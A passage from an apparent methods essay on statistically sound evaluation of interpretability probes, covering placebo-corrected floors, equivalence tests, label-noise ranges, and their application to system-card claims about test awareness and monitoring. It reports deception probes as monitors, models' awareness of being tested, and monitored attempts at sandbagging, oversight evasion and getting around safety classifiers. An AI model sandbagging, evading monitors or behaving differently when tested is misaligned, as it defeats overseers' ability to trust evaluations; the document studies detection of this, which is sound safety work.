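Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, shows how much a badly estimated floor can distort conclusions. The study tests whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Braun trains a probe to separate the suspect questions from a reference set the model has not seen, and a text classifier to do the same without access to the model.

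Braun first simulated cases where the model had memorised nothing and the two sets differed only as text. The simplest statistic was the probe's largest advantage over the text classifier at any layer. It wrongly indicated memorisation in 3% of simulations when the text classifier had 96 features, as many as the probe, and in 99% when it had 1,200. The larger classifier needed more data to find the same difference, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57 and the floor was too low. Adding thousands of word counts to a floor to make it stricter may therefore make it easier to beat.

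Two further shortcuts raised the false positive rate. Resampling the questions without retraining the probe gave a rate of up to 9%, while shuffling the labels and retraining gave about 2%. Estimating the baseline from half as many questions as the main comparison gave 22% in one of two simulators, compared with 7% when both used the same number of questions.

Braun's final statistic looks at how accuracy changes from layer to layer. The layers have weights w that add up to zero, so any constant floor cancels out. Braun also subtracts a placebo, which is the accuracy of probes that separate two parts of the reference set:

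statistic = sum over layers of w × (accuracy − placebo accuracy).

The model has seen neither part, so the placebo measures how well a probe can separate the two at each layer using ordinary differences in wording. This version kept the false positive rate close to the intended rate in simulation.

Braun then applied it to a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its makers had inserted a random subset of the test questions from PIQA, a commonsense benchmark, into the training data either 7 or 50 times. Because the subset was random, the text of the inserted questions should not differ systematically from that of the withheld ones. Consistent with this, a text classifier scored only 0.51 to 0.52.

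| Copies in training data | Text the probe read | Statistic | p-value with the placebo treated as exact | Placebo's standard deviation relative to the null's | p-value with the placebo's variance included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.0035 | 0.210 | 1.30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.0049 | 0.080 | 1.56 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0108 | 0.0075 | 1.31 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 1.30 | 0.803 |

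The third row's p-value of 0.0075 suggested a detection, but it was calculated as if the placebo were a fixed number. The placebo depends on how the researcher happens to divide the reference set. Braun re-estimated it with eight random seeds, and in all four tests it varied more than the null distribution, which is the spread of the statistic under shuffled labels. In the third row, the placebo's spread was 1.31 times the null's. Because independent variances add, the true spread is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, times what the first p-value assumed. This raises the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun does not conclude either way.

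Other evidence also suggested that the result was due to chance. Seven copies gave a stronger result than fifty, the two text lengths gave opposite signs for the same questions, and the statistic was not significant before the placebo correction. Braun's simulations had not revealed the problem because they split the reference set on a variable closely tied to the one that made the questions differ. On real text, researchers have only a rough proxy for that variable, and in further simulations a poor proxy raised the placebo's standard deviation about twentyfold.

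Braun proposes re-estimating the correction at least eight times and reporting its standard deviation beside that of the null. If the two are equal, the usual p-value leaves out half of the total variance. The estimate of the added noise is approximate because it assumes that the placebo's errors are normally distributed and independent of the rest. Researchers should therefore treat a result near the significance threshold as unresolved.

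### Equivalence testing

None of Braun's four tests detected memorisation, but that isn't evidence that the model had no trace of it, because a small study often finds nothing significant even when there is a real effect. For example, with ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is not significantly above chance, but the true value could easily be 0.80.

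To claim that an effect is absent, the researcher assumes that it is at least as large as some margin δ and tries to reject that assumption. The standard method uses two one-sided tests. For an AUROC, the first is used to rule out values of 0.5 + δ or more, and the second to rule out values of 0.5 − δ or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two values. A claim that a probe cannot read a concept needs only the first test.

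Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this method to test whether language models can report changes to their own activations. Ferrara altered the activations in some runs and left them alone in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, the answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007. Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara calculated the smallest one the data support:

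smallest δ = AUROC − 0.5 + z × SE,

where z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The result was below 0.0015. As a check, a model fine-tuned to report such changes went through the same procedure and gave the right answer in all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. This shows that the procedure registers a very strong effect, though not that it would register a weak one.

The bound is probably so tight because the answers hardly varied. Scores without ties would have a standard error of about 0.004 with this many trials. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its stated confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. Linear probes on the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara's evidence for absence therefore applies only to the yes-or-no answers. A bound from a linear probe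 is similarly limited because it covers only one form of readout at one layer.

The margin sets how large a difference can be and still count as absent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 percentage points to compare the two languages. All 12 models tested met it, though four showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, which the paper calls "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". With a margin of 3 points, some of those four models would have failed.

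Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports their claim. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the activations of tool-using models, tested a margin of 7 points that a reviewer had suggested, and all five intervals fell inside it. The paper still labels the analysis exploratory, because its authors had already seen the main results and nobody had shown independently that 7 points was negligible.

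For a deception probe, evaluators can choose the threshold by considering what a monitor with that score could do. If the probe's outputs for deceptive and honest replies follow normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to catching about 24% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 5%. Evaluators who consider that too weak to matter can set the threshold at 0.75. Evaluators who would change their conclusion about the model because of even a weak signal need a lower threshold and more data. The threshold also has to be above the corrected floor, since a probe can reach the floor using only the text cues.

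### A worked case

Evaluators want to know whether a model represents that a reply is deceptive. They train a probe on separate data and test it on 400 transcripts, half of them labelled deceptive. Two judges have labelled every transcript and agree on 82%. The evaluators grade the probe against the first judge's labels. The probe's AUROC is 0.62, with a 95% interval of about 0.565 to 0.675. A classifier that sees only the text scores 0.60. Before the test, the evaluators set a corrected AUROC of 0.75 as the threshold for claiming that the model "lacks" this representation.

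The evaluators start with the raw scores, where the probe is 0.02 above the floor and each score has a standard error of about 0.028. If the errors of the two scores correlate at 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 0.028, and its interval runs from −0.035 to 0.075. The interval includes zero even with a correlation of 0.9, so the evaluators can't conclude "has", and no correction for label noise will change that.

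To justify the word "lacks", they need to know how much the label errors lowered the score. If the two judges are equally accurate, make independent errors and agree 82% of the time, then each is wrong 10% of the time and the noise factor g is 0.80.

| | Observed | Corrected with g = 0.80 | Corrected with g between 0.65 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUROC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| 95% interval | 0.565 to 0.675 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
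| Text-only floor | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.61 to 0.65 |

With g fixed at 0.80, the upper limit is 0.72, which is below the threshold. The evaluators still can't declare the concept absent, because they don't know that g is 0.80. Sampling error in the agreement rate alone allows values of g from about 0.75 to 0.85.

The assumptions about the judges matter more. If two judges are each wrong on 17.5% of transcripts and their errors correlate at 0.38, they agree on 82% of transcripts and g is 0.65. That correlation is realistic for language-model judges, since it lies between the averages that Hossain and colleagues found for ten judges and for three leading models. The first judge may also be better than the second. If their error rates are 5% and 14%, they agree just as often, but g is 0.90.

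With g at 0.65, the upper limit rises to 0.77, above the threshold. Combining the worst noise factor with the upper end of a 95% interval is cautious, but the 90% interval normally used in equivalence tests still puts the limit above it, at 0.755. The score therefore supports neither claim, and the verdict is "undetermined".

The calculation also shows which further work would help. If experts rechecked about 150 randomly chosen transcripts and found error rates of 10% in both labelled groups, g would very probably be above 0.70, and the upper limit would fall just below 0.75. Establishing "has" would take far more work. If the probe's lead over the floor stayed at 0.02, the evaluators would need about 3,000 transcripts to show that the lead wasn't due to chance.

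Even with better labels, a verdict of "lacks" would also require testing the procedure on a planted signal, in this case one that the best linear probe could read with an AUROC of 0.75. If the trained probes reached a corrected AUROC of only 0.65 on that signal because training data was limited, the original result would look just like a signal at the threshold. The most useful figure to report is how often the whole procedure returns "lacks" when such a signal is present.

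### Reporting a range

When a ceiling is uncertain, a single corrected score is misleading. Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval whenever researchers have only a lower bound on the noise ceiling:

from the raw score to (raw score / lower bound on the ceiling), with a maximum of 1.

The lower end of the range is the raw score because the true ceiling could be as high as 1, in which case the score needs no correction. The upper end is the raw score divided by the lowest plausible ceiling. If a probe correlates with the average rating at 0.45 and the ceiling is at least 0.60, the range is 0.45 to 0.75. With a raw correlation of 0.65, the upper end would be 1.08, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so the range is 0.65 to 1. The data then can't rule out that the probe predicts the noise-free ratings perfectly.

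This range covers only uncertainty about the ceiling. With 200 transcripts, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.55. Dividing the upper end of that interval by 0.60 gives a full range of 0.33 to 0.92. The upper end of the full range is reliable only if the 0.60 bound is, and shared label errors can make that bound too high.

For AUROC, researchers have to divide the margin above 0.5, not the whole score, by the noise factor. In the worked case, the lowest plausible noise factor is 0.65, so a perfect probe would have an observed AUROC of at least 0.825. The probe's observed AUROC is 0.62, so the correct range is 0.62 to 0.68 (0.5 + 0.12/0.65). Dividing the whole score by 0.825 would instead give 0.75, and the same mistake would give a probe that guesses at random an AUROC of 0.61.

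A claim that a model has a concept rests on the raw score, and a claim that it lacks the concept rests on the upper end of the range. The midpoint is no better an estimate than any other value in the range, because the data don't make a ceiling halfway between the bound and 1 more likely than any other ceiling between them.

### Applying the verdicts to system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, and some statements in them rely on the model's internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure for awareness of being tested from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect test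 awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These scores come from a judge, not a linear probe, so they can't be corrected like an AUROC. The same questions about the floor and the label errors still apply. Suppose the judge gives a high score to a share s of the transcripts in which test awareness really shaped a choice, and to a share f of the others. The true share is then

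true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f).

If s is 0.90 and f is 0.10, the true share for Mythos 5.2 is 41%. If f is 0.30, it is 22%. If the judge's false-alarm rate f is the same for every model, it can't be much above 32%, or Opus 5 would have received more high scores than it did. Even with f at 32% and s at 100%, the true share for Mythos 5.2 would be 16%. This supports "has" in the weak sense that test awareness shaped at least some of the model's choices. That conclusion depends on equal false-alarm rates, which might not hold for a newer model whose readouts mention tests more often.

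The difference between 43% for one model and 36% for another is statistically significant only with at least about 370 independent transcripts per model, and transcripts built from the same scenario are not fully independent.

To reach a firm verdict, readers would need several figures that the percentages don't provide:

- the judge's false-alarm rate on transcripts where test awareness played no part
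- its detection rate on cases where researchers know that it did
- the number of independent scenarios
- the share of high scores when the judge sees the same transcripts without the internal readouts, which would serve as a floor

The post argues that the card leaves the prevalence of test awareness unclear, partly because disclosure is incomplete, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes behaviour. The second gap matters more for safety because test awareness might make a model behave better or worse, and readers can't determine which from the 43% or a corrected version of it.

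Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a finding of the opposite kind, from monitoring of the model's use inside the company rather than from its activations. The monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". As a description of what the monitoring found, this needs no correction. To turn it into a claim that such behaviour is absent, readers would need the number of completions N and the share s of real cases that the monitoring catches. With no detections, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about

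3 / (N × s).

For a million completions, this is 6 per million if the monitoring catches half of cases, and 300 per million if it catches 1%. The same card reports that attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the monitoring caught half of these, the true rate could be up to 0.02%. Anthropic could estimate s by planting known cases in the monitored completions and counting how many the monitoring catches.

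### What a paper should report

Missing details can make a claim impossible to check. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, using a margin of 2 percentage points fixed in advance. It classed one claim as impossible to assess because of missing reporting, and its table gives no number of test questions for that claim. For probes, Garg recommends that every study report the floor, the ceiling and the share of headroom recovered next to the raw score. Braun adds that any null result needs a statement of the weakest signal the method could have detected. Together with the conditions for the three verdicts, this gives a short list:

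- the exact claim, the choice of floor and the threshold for absence, all fixed before the results
- the raw score with its interval, the numbers of training and test examples in each class, and how the researchers chose the layer
- the floor, the information it uses, and an interval for the difference between probe and floor
- the number of labels per example, the agreement between labellers, and error rates from an independent check
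- the range from the raw score to the score corrected with the lowest plausible ceiling
- how much the floor and the ceiling vary when the researchers re-estimate them on other splits of the data
- the strengths of any planted signals and how often the procedure found each one
- the verdict, including "undetermined"
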